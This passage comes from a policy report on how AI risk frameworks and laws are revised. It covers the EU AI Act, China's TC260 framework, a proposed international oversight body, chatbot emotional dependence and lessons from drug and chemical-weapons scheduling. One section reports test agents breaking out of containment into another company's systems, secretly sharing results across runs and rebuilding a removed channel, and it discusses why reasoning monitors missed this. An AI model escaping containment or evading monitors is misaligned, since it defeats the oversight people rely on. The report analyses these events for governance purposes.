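The first version divided risks into those inherent in the technology, such as biased training data or models that attackers can fool, and those that come from its use, such as cyberattacks or the spread of weapons knowledge. The second version added "derivative" risks, the wider effects of many people using AI. These include disruption to jobs, strain on energy and other resources, damage to education and original thinking, and addiction to chatbots that act like people. They also include AI escaping human control, which the first version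 mentioned more briefly.

The committee also added a five-level scale for grading risks, from low to extremely serious. Grades take into account what the system is for, how capable it is and how many people use it. The scale has no numerical thresholds like the EU's 10^25 FLOP, so two assessors could easily give the same system different grades.

Twelve months between versions is fast for a government, though TC260 was revising voluntary guidance, not a law. The framework has influence mainly because TC260 also writes the national standards that Chinese regulators and companies use.

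A third version would have been due in September 2026 on the same cycle. It isn't clear whether the committee has issued one, and two versions are too few to show that it updates the document regularly.

### An international body to monitor AI safety

None of these scanners can call governments together when it finds a new risk, but Finland and Norway want to create a body that could. On 21 September 2026, the same day as the UN panel's brief, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a statement that 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada and Australia. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.

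The text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

- Companies should have transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN member states should "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

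The last part of the third request matters most here, because requiring governments to meet when a model crosses a threshold would give them a duty to respond, even if they did nothing after meeting. But the signatories left the thresholds for later. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement isn't binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France hadn't signed it.

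Stubb would like something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, relaying an interview with Politico, reports that he was willing to leave the form open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. Støre hoped the G7 and G20, two smaller groups of large economies, would take up the idea.

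Some critics thought the approach was too slow. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that negotiating a global agreement takes years, during which companies can carry on as before. He would rather see the EU and the US enforce the laws they have, including those against hacking, and hold developers liable (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Negotiation does take years, but existing laws don't help much with a risk that nobody has listed, and governments could enforce those laws while they negotiate.

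The idea moved a little further on 9 November, when nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration at a meeting called by President Macron. Britain and France signed this one, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The US and China again did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories welcome the Finnish and Norwegian call as part of the groundwork for cooperation. They commit to early-warning systems and to sharing information about serious incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", a useful wording because it covers warning signs as well as harm. They do not commit to a new body, and recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This is weaker than the September statement, which gave a rough idea of what the institution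 would do.

*International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement.

By early December 2026, the body was still a proposal, with no agreed form, budget or date. The EU supports it and is raising it in the G7, the G20 and the UN. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has acknowledged that the US opposes international regulation. The EU hopes that the Democrats' victory in November's congressional elections will help, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, though von der Leyen expects this to take time. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, which may be a rival to the Finnish and Norwegian idea or a version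 of it. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and has promised to put AI high on the agenda, so that is probably the next real opportunity to advance the proposal.

### Who has to respond

| Scanner | Who receives its findings | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | The governments that back it | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | British ministers; developers whose models it tests | Nothing by law |
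| OECD incident monitor | Anyone who looks | Nothing; the Commission chose to use it |
| UN scientific panel | UN member states | Nothing beyond discussing it at a yearly meeting |
| AI Office's monitoring | The Commission itself | Nothing fixed, except a decision within two weeks on an alert from the EU's scientific panel |
| China's framework | Developers and standards writers in China | Nothing directly |

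Under the EU Code, signatories must search for risks that the Code doesn't list. If the AI Office endorsed the UN panel, every signatory would have to consider the panel's briefs in that search.

Most of the changes described so far had causes other than scanners' reports, such as the Grok scandal, the White House's instructions to NIST and the Hugging Face intrusion. Scanners may have helped people understand these events, but it is hard to find a case where a report alone led anyone to change a list.

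Members of the UN panel point out that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. A body that looks for new risks will report late if it waits for solid proof, but if it reports early, officials can easily justify waiting for more evidence.

### Shared authors, shared evidence

Agreement between the reports is also weaker evidence for officials than it seems, because the reports share people and sources. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's scientific panel. METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, the UN panel used its findings, and the Commission has hired METR to help watch for loss of control. United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception* lists the first *International AI Safety Report* and another paper led by Bengio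 as further reading.

If three reports warn about the same risk, an official might count three confirmations when there was only one investigation, which overlapping groups of people read and repeated. The bigger worry is a risk that none of the reports mentions, because people who read the same papers and know each other are likely to overlook the same risks.

This overlap isn't a good reason for Bengio to resign from two of his posts, because few people understand these systems well, and METR was one of the few groups OpenAI let in to look at what happened. The overlap is also smaller outside catastrophic risks, because the UN panel has experts on subjects such as culture and child safety. But a group that looked for new risks in different evidence, such as complaints to consumer bodies or hospital records, would add more than another review of the same research.

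Incident data could provide some of that variety, but they mostly cover harms that have already happened. The OECD's category of hazards helps a little because it includes near misses, but only those that journalists hear about. Journalists usually don't hear about a near miss inside a company unless the company discloses it. The UN panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a good reason to pool reports.

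Slow harms are missing for a different reason. If a chatbot makes one user a little more isolated every month, there is no single event to record as an incident. The British institute found emotional dependence because it looked for it, using a survey and a study of one forum.

### Would a duty to act politicise the science?

Defenders of the present arrangement usually argue that scientists can speak freely because their findings don't automatically trigger any action. If every risk named in the UN panel's yearly report had to become a rule within twelve months, companies and governments would fight over each sentence before publication and over who gets appointed to the panel. Some scientists would also hold back tentative warnings because of the rules they would trigger, and those warnings are the most valuable result of the search for new risks.

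The UN's mandate for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI separates scientific assessment from policymaking. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes it as "strictly scientific, non-political" and says that its work should be relevant to policy without prescribing any. So in the September brief, the panel reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle dangerous systems and offered their practices as options for decision-makers.

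This is a good argument against making rules follow automatically from a report. It is less convincing as an argument against any duty at all, partly because keeping the panel powerless hasn't kept politics out. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, before the panel had published anything. President Trump has since dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax", and a milder mandate seems unlikely to have changed his mind.

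Officials can have a duty to respond and still keep the decision. A government could be required to answer a warning publicly by a fixed date but remain free to disagree with it. Scientists would still feel some pressure, since a warning that forces a minister to reply is more of a nuisance than one the minister can ignore. But they would feel far less pressure than if their findings in effect set the rules.

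The EU's qualified alert comes nearest to this, with a deadline for officials but no duty to explain a decision to do nothing.

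## How quickly and reliably have these procedures worked?

Hardly anyone has a duty to respond to a warning, so the best way to judge these procedures is to follow real cases. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. This involved both loss of control and cyber offence, which were already on the main lists of severe risks. By contrast, emotional dependence on chatbots was missing from them when the first cases came to light in 2023, and it is still missing.

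### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face is an American platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack on it began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, while OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software in a test environment meant to contain them. More than 700 agents running on the two models took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), apparently to do better on their test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions from the attack.

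Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. In all three, a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet.

OpenAI's containment and monitoring failed, and adding a risk category wouldn't have prevented any of this. Both companies had already undertaken to assess loss of control and cyber offence by signing the EU Code, and OpenAI's own framework had a threshold for cyber offence.

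Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, describes a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference on 5 August. Agents in supposedly separate test runs had been sharing results. OpenAI's monitoring missed this, and staff found out about two months later because of an unrelated outage. They removed the shared channel and fixed the weaknesses behind it. Within two days, a model that was still running had rebuilt the channel, and the intrusion into Hugging Face followed.

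One of the main ways to monitor agents is to read the reasoning that models write down as they work. Küsters argues that the difficulty in this case was mostly in finding a few dangerous runs among very many, since some of the agents apparently recognised in their written reasoning that what they were doing was illegitimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company does 10 million test runs and 1,000 of them contain something dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 900 true alarms and 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The incriminating passage is easy to find afterwards, once somebody knows which run to read.

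### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The AI Act's list of risks was adequate too, but it was doubtful whether the Act covered the intrusion. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but Küsters argues that this duty applies only to models already on the market. The model behind the intrusion was unreleased and the test was internal, so he concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the incident to the AI Office.

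The exemption has a sensible purpose, because researchers need to build and test a model before they can show that it meets the rules for a finished product. But companies also run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release, when an escape is perhaps most likely.

The exemption doesn't extend to "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental escape. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued instead that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Legal experts doubt this, according to Hardwareluxx.

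Under the official's reading, the Act would apply only after a model has escaped, so a company would have no duty under it to prevent the escape. The theory that Bloomberg heard from people close to the Commission avoids this problem by treating the company's earlier failure to assess the risk as the breach. The Code gives that theory some support, because its signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Code can't create duties that go beyond the Act, so a court would still have to decide what the exemption means.

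It is similarly unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses internally for real work but doesn't sell. Apollo Research argues that it does, unless the company developed and uses them solely for scientific research, but acknowledges that the question is still open. California's SB 53, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from internal use. But they must report a loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed, and the Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report it under the law's separate provision on models that deceive their developers, depending on how a court read "deceive".

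### What regulators did, and when

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had briefed them on the incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission couldn't compel the companies to disclose more until its enforcement powers began two days later. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a European association of small technology firms that called Europe's response so far "silence".

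The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, within four weeks of gaining its new powers. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported them on 26 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Only one of the two sets of requests concerned safety. Mondaq says the other, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries. The Commission didn't name the recipients, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

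In mid-October, the press reported requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, said the Commission had found the companies' voluntary answers insufficient. The reported subjects (security, outside evaluation and monitoring of use) matched those of the August requests, so some reports may describe the earlier letters.

The Commission sent its follow-up questions about the escapes on 6 November, about fifteen weeks after the public learned of the intrusion. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission also wanted to know which models had behaved this way. She said other companies had had incidents too. According to Punto Informatico, she had mentioned Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations in October.

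By early December the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a fine. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was still assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings, which could begin in December or slip to January.

In the United States, NIST and two security agencies published their voluntary practices for agent incidents in October, about three months after the intrusion. Virkkunen said several US states were investigating too. Soares reported that lawmakers were proposing an AI "kill switch" that would let developers suspend or shut down a model that posed a severe risk.

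### Emotional dependence on chatbots

The first widely reported cases date from early 2023. In February, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company behind Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The same month, Replika removed its erotic features, and many users described their reaction as grief. In late March, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man who had confided in a chatbot on the Chai app for about six weeks. His widow believed he would still be alive if he hadn't used the chatbot. He had already been very anxious about climate change, so the chatbot's part in his death is uncertain.

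Many more people heard about the problem in October 2024, when Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death. These cases combine several possible harms, including dependence, bad responses to a crisis, and isolation from family. They are evidence of a problem, but they don't show how common dependence is.

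Companies have since published better evidence on that. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers had randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but not how long people used it, so loneliness may have led people to chat more. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI used its own definitions, and outsiders could not check the estimate.

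The companies changed their products much faster than anyone changed a list of risks. Character.AI announced new safety measures on the day of Garcia's lawsuit, introduced a separate model for teenagers two months later, and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raine lawsuit. In October it said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. It didn't add the risk to its Preparedness Framework, so the tests aren't tied to a published threshold.

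New York was the first state to act specifically on companion chatbots. Its law, which Governor Hochul signed in May 2025, took effect on 5 November. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It imposes similar duties, adds protections for children, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. On the same day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them, because he feared it would amount to banning children from using such products.

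The reminders have the same weakness as the EU's transparency duties, because a person can know that a chatbot is a machine and still depend on it. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface made a similar point to Soares, arguing that AI can be very persuasive even when people know they are talking to a chatbot.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The orders were for a study and did not change any rules.

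Shared frameworks have changed unevenly. NIST's Generative AI Profile included emotional attachment to AI systems in July 2024, before the first state law. The EU Code listed public mental health as an example of a possible risk in July 2025, and China's framework added addiction to human-like chatbots in September 2025. But the Code's four compulsory risks and the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk are unchanged. In the EU, officials marked AI companions for monitoring in May 2026, and the Advisory Forum discussed advising on them in November.

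The EU could also act through the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The Act has applied more strictly to ChatGPT since the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. In an analysis that Uuk summarises, Böswald sees it as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, including risks to children. But it doesn't cover how companies build or train models. She recommends that the Commission's platform team and the AI Office develop a shared way of assessing risks, because both could currently miss a risk that each assumes the other is handling.

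Consumer law is a reasonable way to deal with dependence on a companion app, and New York and California have begun to use it. It works less well for the underlying model, because many apps can use the same model and only its developer can test whether a new version makes people more attached. That is a reason to include dependence on lists of severe risks, although some people would say it doesn't belong there because those lists exist to make companies prepare for disasters.

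### How long each change has taken

The table divides each revision lag into the three stages defined earlier. Figures are in months, rounded to the nearest half, and run to early December 2026.

| Change | Clock starts | Detection | Decision | Application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on escapes during testing | Companies confirm the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Days | Unfinished after 4; no proposed text | Not started | 4 so far |
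| Chatbot dependence: California's SB 243 | Belgian newspaper report, March 2023 | 22 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 33 |
| Chatbot dependence: the EU Code's compulsory risks | Same report | Unfinished after 44 | Not started | Not started | 44 so far |
| 10^25 FLOP threshold | Commission's expert work begins, September 2024 | None counted | Unfinished after 27 | Not started | 27 so far |
| EU ban on intimate-imagery systems | DeepNude coverage, June 2019 | 80 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 89 |
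| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 7 | 13 | No set date, as it is voluntary | 20 to publication |

The detection period for the California law ends in January 2025, when a senator introduced the bill. The period for the intimate-imagery ban ends with Spain's proposal in February 2026, and the period for the profile ends with NIST's working group in mid-2023. The first row measures how long it has taken to clarify the law, because the category already existed.

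The totals depend heavily on the starting dates. The total for the intimate-imagery ban would be 11 months instead of 89 if counted from the Grok scandal, and California's would be 14 instead of 33 if counted from Garcia's lawsuit. For the compute threshold, counting from the first press report of a planned change would give 16 months. Later starting dates are fairer to lawmakers, who could not realistically have banned every unpleasant app in 2019, but less fair to the people who were harmed before lawmakers noticed.

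The time each stage took is more informative than the total. For intimate imagery and dependence, detection took most of the time, and both changes moved quickly once a bill existed. By contrast, the Commission began reviewing the compute threshold almost as soon as the Act was in force but has not yet reached a decision. The companies told the Commission about the intrusion directly, and the remaining question is what the law should require.

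Six cases are far too few to give a rate, such as "new risks take about three years to reach the rules". The three finished cases took 47 months on average, but 26.5 without the intimate-imagery ban. The other three are unfinished, so their times can only get longer. The table also covers only cases that became well known, which leaves out harms that regulators dealt with quietly and harms that nobody has noticed yet. Calculating a rate would require a list of all the new risks that appeared in a given period, and making that list would require solving the detection problem first.

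### What a year's lag means

One way to put a lag in perspective is to compare it with how fast models improve. METR measures this as a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, close to recent estimates. The growth during a lag is then:

growth factor = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

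If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during a 12-month lag. Models that could complete one-hour tasks when someone first noticed a risk would be able to complete eight-hour tasks by the time a rule applied. Cutting the lag to nine months would reduce that growth to a factor of about 4.8. METR put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to early 2025, and at that rate task length would grow by a factor of only about 3.3 in 12 months.

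This doesn't mean the risk is eight times as great. Time horizons are measured mostly on software and research tasks in controlled tests, and a model that fails half the time may be of little use to an attacker who gets only one attempt. Harm also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards the company has added and how well the targets defend themselves, which better models can also help them do.

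Risk may also rise more slowly than capability for a while and then jump. An increase from one minute to eight probably makes no difference to a hospital's security, but an increase from two hours to sixteen might let a model complete a whole attack that used to need a person's help partway through.

The time horizon may be almost useless for judging emotional dependence. People were attached to Replika in early 2023, when chatbots could do very little by themselves. The number of users, the hours they spend and the chatbot's design probably matter much more. The calculation is therefore most useful for cyber offence and loss of control, as a warning that a new rule may be based on tests of much weaker models than those it will cover.

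### Were the changes any good?

A quick procedure can still produce a poor rule. Under the standard given earlier, a procedure is reliable if it catches real risks, avoids false alarms and relies on evidence.

In the Hugging Face case, the lists already included the risk. The people who drafted the Code named loss of control a year before there was a prominent example, which is real evidence in the lists' favour. Detecting and reporting escapes proved unreliable. OpenAI's monitoring missed the early signs, and Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. According to the European Commission, people who work with AI companies can report possible violations securely through a tool that the AI Office runs. That should help when employees know about an incident, but not when nobody at the company has noticed it.

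NIST's profile was good at identifying risks early but less effective at protecting people, because companies can ignore it. California's chatbot law covers fewer harms but gives injured people a right to sue.

It is harder to say whether the chatbot laws could be a false alarm, because much of the research on dependence can't yet separate cause from effect. But the duties in New York and California are light, mostly reminders and crisis procedures, so passing them on incomplete evidence was reasonable even if dependence turns out to be rarer than it looks. The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed would have needed stronger evidence. The compute threshold has the clearest problem with false alarms, because it now covers many models that are no longer among the most advanced. A faster review by the Commission would not have prevented this.

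The intimate-imagery ban rests on good evidence of harm, but it came quickly because a bill happened to be open to amendment. A reliable procedure would act as quickly on the next equally serious harm, and there is no evidence in this record that the EU's would.

### Is the EU keeping up?

Virkkunen defended the EU's rules on 25 August, telling the Finnish broadcaster Yle that losing control of AI was a risk that "has been taken into account" and must continue to be (Cakirtekin, 2026). She pointed to companies' duties under the AI Act to assess risks continuously and maintain safety mechanisms. Another Commission official had said in July that the incidents showed how important it was for developers to monitor their models.

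Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who criticised the Commission's working methods, worked on the AI Act and doesn't think having the right rules is enough. According to Key4biz's *AI, fuoco amico su von der Leyen*, he told Politico in September that enforcement wasn't where it should be, even though the Act requires companies to guard against losing control of their models. He also thinks the Commission has neglected liability, meaning the rules on when a company must pay for harm its AI causes.

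Critics often cite the size of the AI Office's safety unit, which the New York Times put at about 40 people. Other counts are similar. Pisonero Hernández reported in June, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, that Virkkunen had told Parliament the unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026) reported 36 staff in July, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and a Commission official told Soares the unit had 38. The whole office had 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance.

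Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed the office's 38 new posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Some reports have overstated how soon the office will grow, including Fortune (2026), which wrote that the EU "is now expanding" it.

Forty people could be enough to question a few companies about their documents, but not to do what the companies did after the summer's incidents, when one reconstructed 17,600 actions and another reviewed 140,000 test runs. The office therefore has to rely largely on the companies' own accounts. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, it also relied on their goodwill for access to models. After four or five meetings, the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested. Since August the Commission has been able to demand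 access, but it hasn't announced doing so.

Virkkunen is right about the list of risks. Voss's view of how well the Act has worked in practice is better supported so far, though the Commission could not compel anything before 2 August and used its powers within weeks. More staff also wouldn't settle whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong. Küsters suggested that the Commission could clarify through the Code or guidance how companies should report such incidents, but it doesn't appear to have done so by early December.

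Von der Leyen and senior Commission officials discussed AI at length at a meeting outside Brussels on 4 September, but afterwards were still unsure whether to regulate more, partly because other countries might not follow. The Indian Express' *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, which carries the New York Times article, also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU's scientific panel, as saying that "there are no adults in this room," although people assume there are.

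In November, civil-society groups including The Future Society urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market, according to Uuk. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which signed a similar letter in July, told Soares that the Commission should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and shouldn't neglect biological risks just because no visible incident had occurred. She expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027, shortly after the Commission is due to decide whether to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

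## What would make revision faster, and what has been tried in other fields?

Governments struggled to keep lists up to date long before they had AI rules. New drugs and chemical weapons keep appearing that control lists don't cover, and safety standards fall behind the science. Lawmakers have tried emergency listings, warnings that start a deadline, quicker ways to amend treaties, and fixed review dates. AI policy could borrow from each, though none would fit without changes.

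### Emergency listing

US drug law sorts controlled substances into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, contains drugs such as heroin that have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Before the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add a drug permanently, it has to weigh eight factors, including the scientific evidence on the drug's effects, and consult the health department. Meanwhile, a chemist can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell something that isn't on any schedule.

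In 1984, Congress created a faster way to schedule drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) explains that the DEA can temporarily put a substance in Schedule I to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. It has to weigh only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its scale, and the risk to public health. The order lasts up to two years and can be extended by a year in some circumstances. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law, the DEA must give 30 days' notice, and courts can't review the order.

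On 6 February 2018 the DEA used this power on a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances". The order covered thousands of chemicals related to fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that doctors prescribe for pain. Many of these chemicals had unknown effects.

When the two years ran out, the DEA couldn't make the listing permanent. Health officials had suggested to Congress that making the required findings for each chemical wasn't feasible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues*. Congress first extended the order on 6 February 2020, exactly two years after it began, and extended it ten times in all, sometimes in spending bills. U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made the listing permanent in July 2025, by which time the temporary measure, meant for two or three years, had lasted almost seven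 and a half.

It is hard to say whether the order saved lives. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, says the number of deaths from these substances is unknown. Supporters credit the order and a similar ban in China with a sharp fall in fentanyl's relatives on the illegal market. But fentanyl-related overdose deaths kept rising, as members heard at a December 2021 House hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021). Prosecutors seem to have made little use of the order at first. In fiscal years 2019 and 2020, federal courts sentenced three people for trafficking substances in the class and more than 1,900 for trafficking fentanyl itself.

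The listing also had drawbacks. More than 100 civil-rights groups objected that it exposed more people to mandatory minimum prison sentences. A letter in Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021) argued that it would worsen pretrial detention and racial disparities. Federal agencies had proposed a quick way to remove any substance that turned out to be less dangerous. The final law doesn't include one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

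The AI Act has no emergency procedure for delegated acts. Under some other EU laws, an urgent delegated act applies at once, and the Commission has to repeal it if the Parliament or the Council objects. Lawmakers could add such a procedure to the AI Act for the compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses. The four compulsory risks are in the Code of Practice, not the Act, so the signatories would have to agree to treat any risk the AI Office names as systemic for, say, a year. They already have to consider information the Office publishes, so this would formally be a fairly small step. NIST could publish a temporary profile at any time, though nobody would have to follow it.

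The fentanyl order also points to a weakness in letting a state agency add a harm temporarily. Legislators might keep renewing the addition because letting it lapse would look like ignoring a danger.

The biggest difference between drugs and AI is how people identify the danger. Forensic chemists in different countries who analyse the same powder will find the same chemical structure. A model's abilities depend on the tools it has, how long it can work and how skilfully the testers prompt it, so two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model. If an agency listed a new AI capability with 30 days' notice, many developers would have no test for it. An emergency listing would therefore work better if it required steps that companies can take without measuring the capability, such as reporting incidents, keeping logs or switching off a feature.

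The fentanyl class is defined by molecular structure, and critics say it includes inactive substances while missing dangerous opioids with other structures. A 2019 bill would have listed opioids by how they act on the body instead. The AI Act's drafters faced much the same choice when deciding whether to classify models by training compute or capability.

### A warning with a deadline attached

The EU has a separate system for "new psychoactive substances", drugs that imitate the effects of illegal ones but aren't on the United Nations' lists. *Directive (EU) 2017/2103* (2017) describes them as emerging often and spreading fast. Countries report what their police, customs officers and hospitals find to the EU's drugs agency, known until 2024 as the EMCDDA. If a substance looks dangerous enough, the agency assesses its risks, and the EU then decides whether every member state must ban it.

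A reform in 2017 kept these steps but shortened the deadlines, as the EMCDDA announced at the time.

| Step | Rules from 2005 | Rules after the 2017 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for a risk assessment | Council | Commission, within two weeks of the agency's initial report |
| Time for the assessment | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Who decides on a ban | Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Commission, by delegated act |
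| Time for member states to apply it | Up to 12 months | Up to 6 months |

One case from each period gives a rough idea of the reform's effect. Under the old rules, the agency assessed mephedrone, a stimulant, in July 2010. The Council decided on a ban that December, and countries had a year to apply it, so the process took up to 17 months from the assessment. Under the new rules, the agency assessed isotonitazene, a strong opioid, in May 2020. The Commission adopted its act in September, and countries had until about June 2021 to apply it, roughly 13 months after the assessment. Most of the time saved came from giving countries less time to change their own laws. Two drugs are too few to measure the effect reliably, and the comparison leaves out the time before each assessment.

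The reform also took a while. The Commission proposed it in 2016, and it applied from 23 November 2018 (EMCDDA, *New legislation, bringing faster response to new drugs, applies from today*, 2018). It was the EU's third legal framework for these drugs in 20 years, according to the EMCDDA's guidelines on risk assessment.

The qualified alerts of the AI Act's scientific panel resemble this system and have the same two-week deadline. But under the drug rules, if the Commission decides after a risk assessment that a ban isn't necessary, it has to explain its reasons to the Parliament and the Council, whereas the AI Office can close an alert without giving reasons. The Commission could require reasons by changing the panel's working rules, which would need the member states' approval but not a new law.

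Letting the panel send an alert about a kind of risk instead of a particular model would require amending Article 90. The Commission could then have six weeks to assess the alert and a deadline for deciding whether to reopen the Code or draft a delegated act. A US state could similarly require its reviewing agency to answer formal warnings from universities or safety institutes and send the answers to the legislature.

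Police can seize a new drug without asking its maker, and hospitals see the patients. The AI Office usually needs a developer's help, or at least its compliance with a legal demand, to examine an unreleased model. A shorter deadline wouldn't change that, and without something like the national laboratories, it might just produce quicker decisions based on what companies choose to report.

The early-warning system also produces far more warnings than bans. By the end of 2023 the drugs agency was monitoring more than 950 substances, but the EU had banned only a handful under the reformed procedure. The gap isn't necessarily a failure, since many substances disappear from the market and countries can ban drugs themselves. An AI version would need some way to sort its warnings so that the few that matter aren't delayed by the rest.

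### Changing a treaty's lists without ratification

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in 193 countries. It also contains three lists, again called schedules, of chemicals that countries must declare and inspectors can check. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, an ordinary amendment fails if a single country votes against it, and every country that voted for it must then ratify it. The negotiators provided a quicker route for the lists:

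- Any country can propose a change, and the head of the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has 60 days to evaluate it.
- The agency's Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation.
- The recommendation stands if no country objects within another 90 days. If one does, all the member countries decide at their next conference.
- An approved change normally applies to everyone 180 days after the OPCW's head announces it.

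Nobody used this route to add a weapon until after Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of unlisted nerve agents developed by Soviet scientists.

| Date | Step | Months since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 |
| 16 October 2018 | The US, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of Novichoks | 7.4 |
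| 14 January 2019 | Executive Council recommends their proposal | 10.3 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 13.2 |
| 27 November 2019 | Member countries approve the change by consensus | 20.8 |
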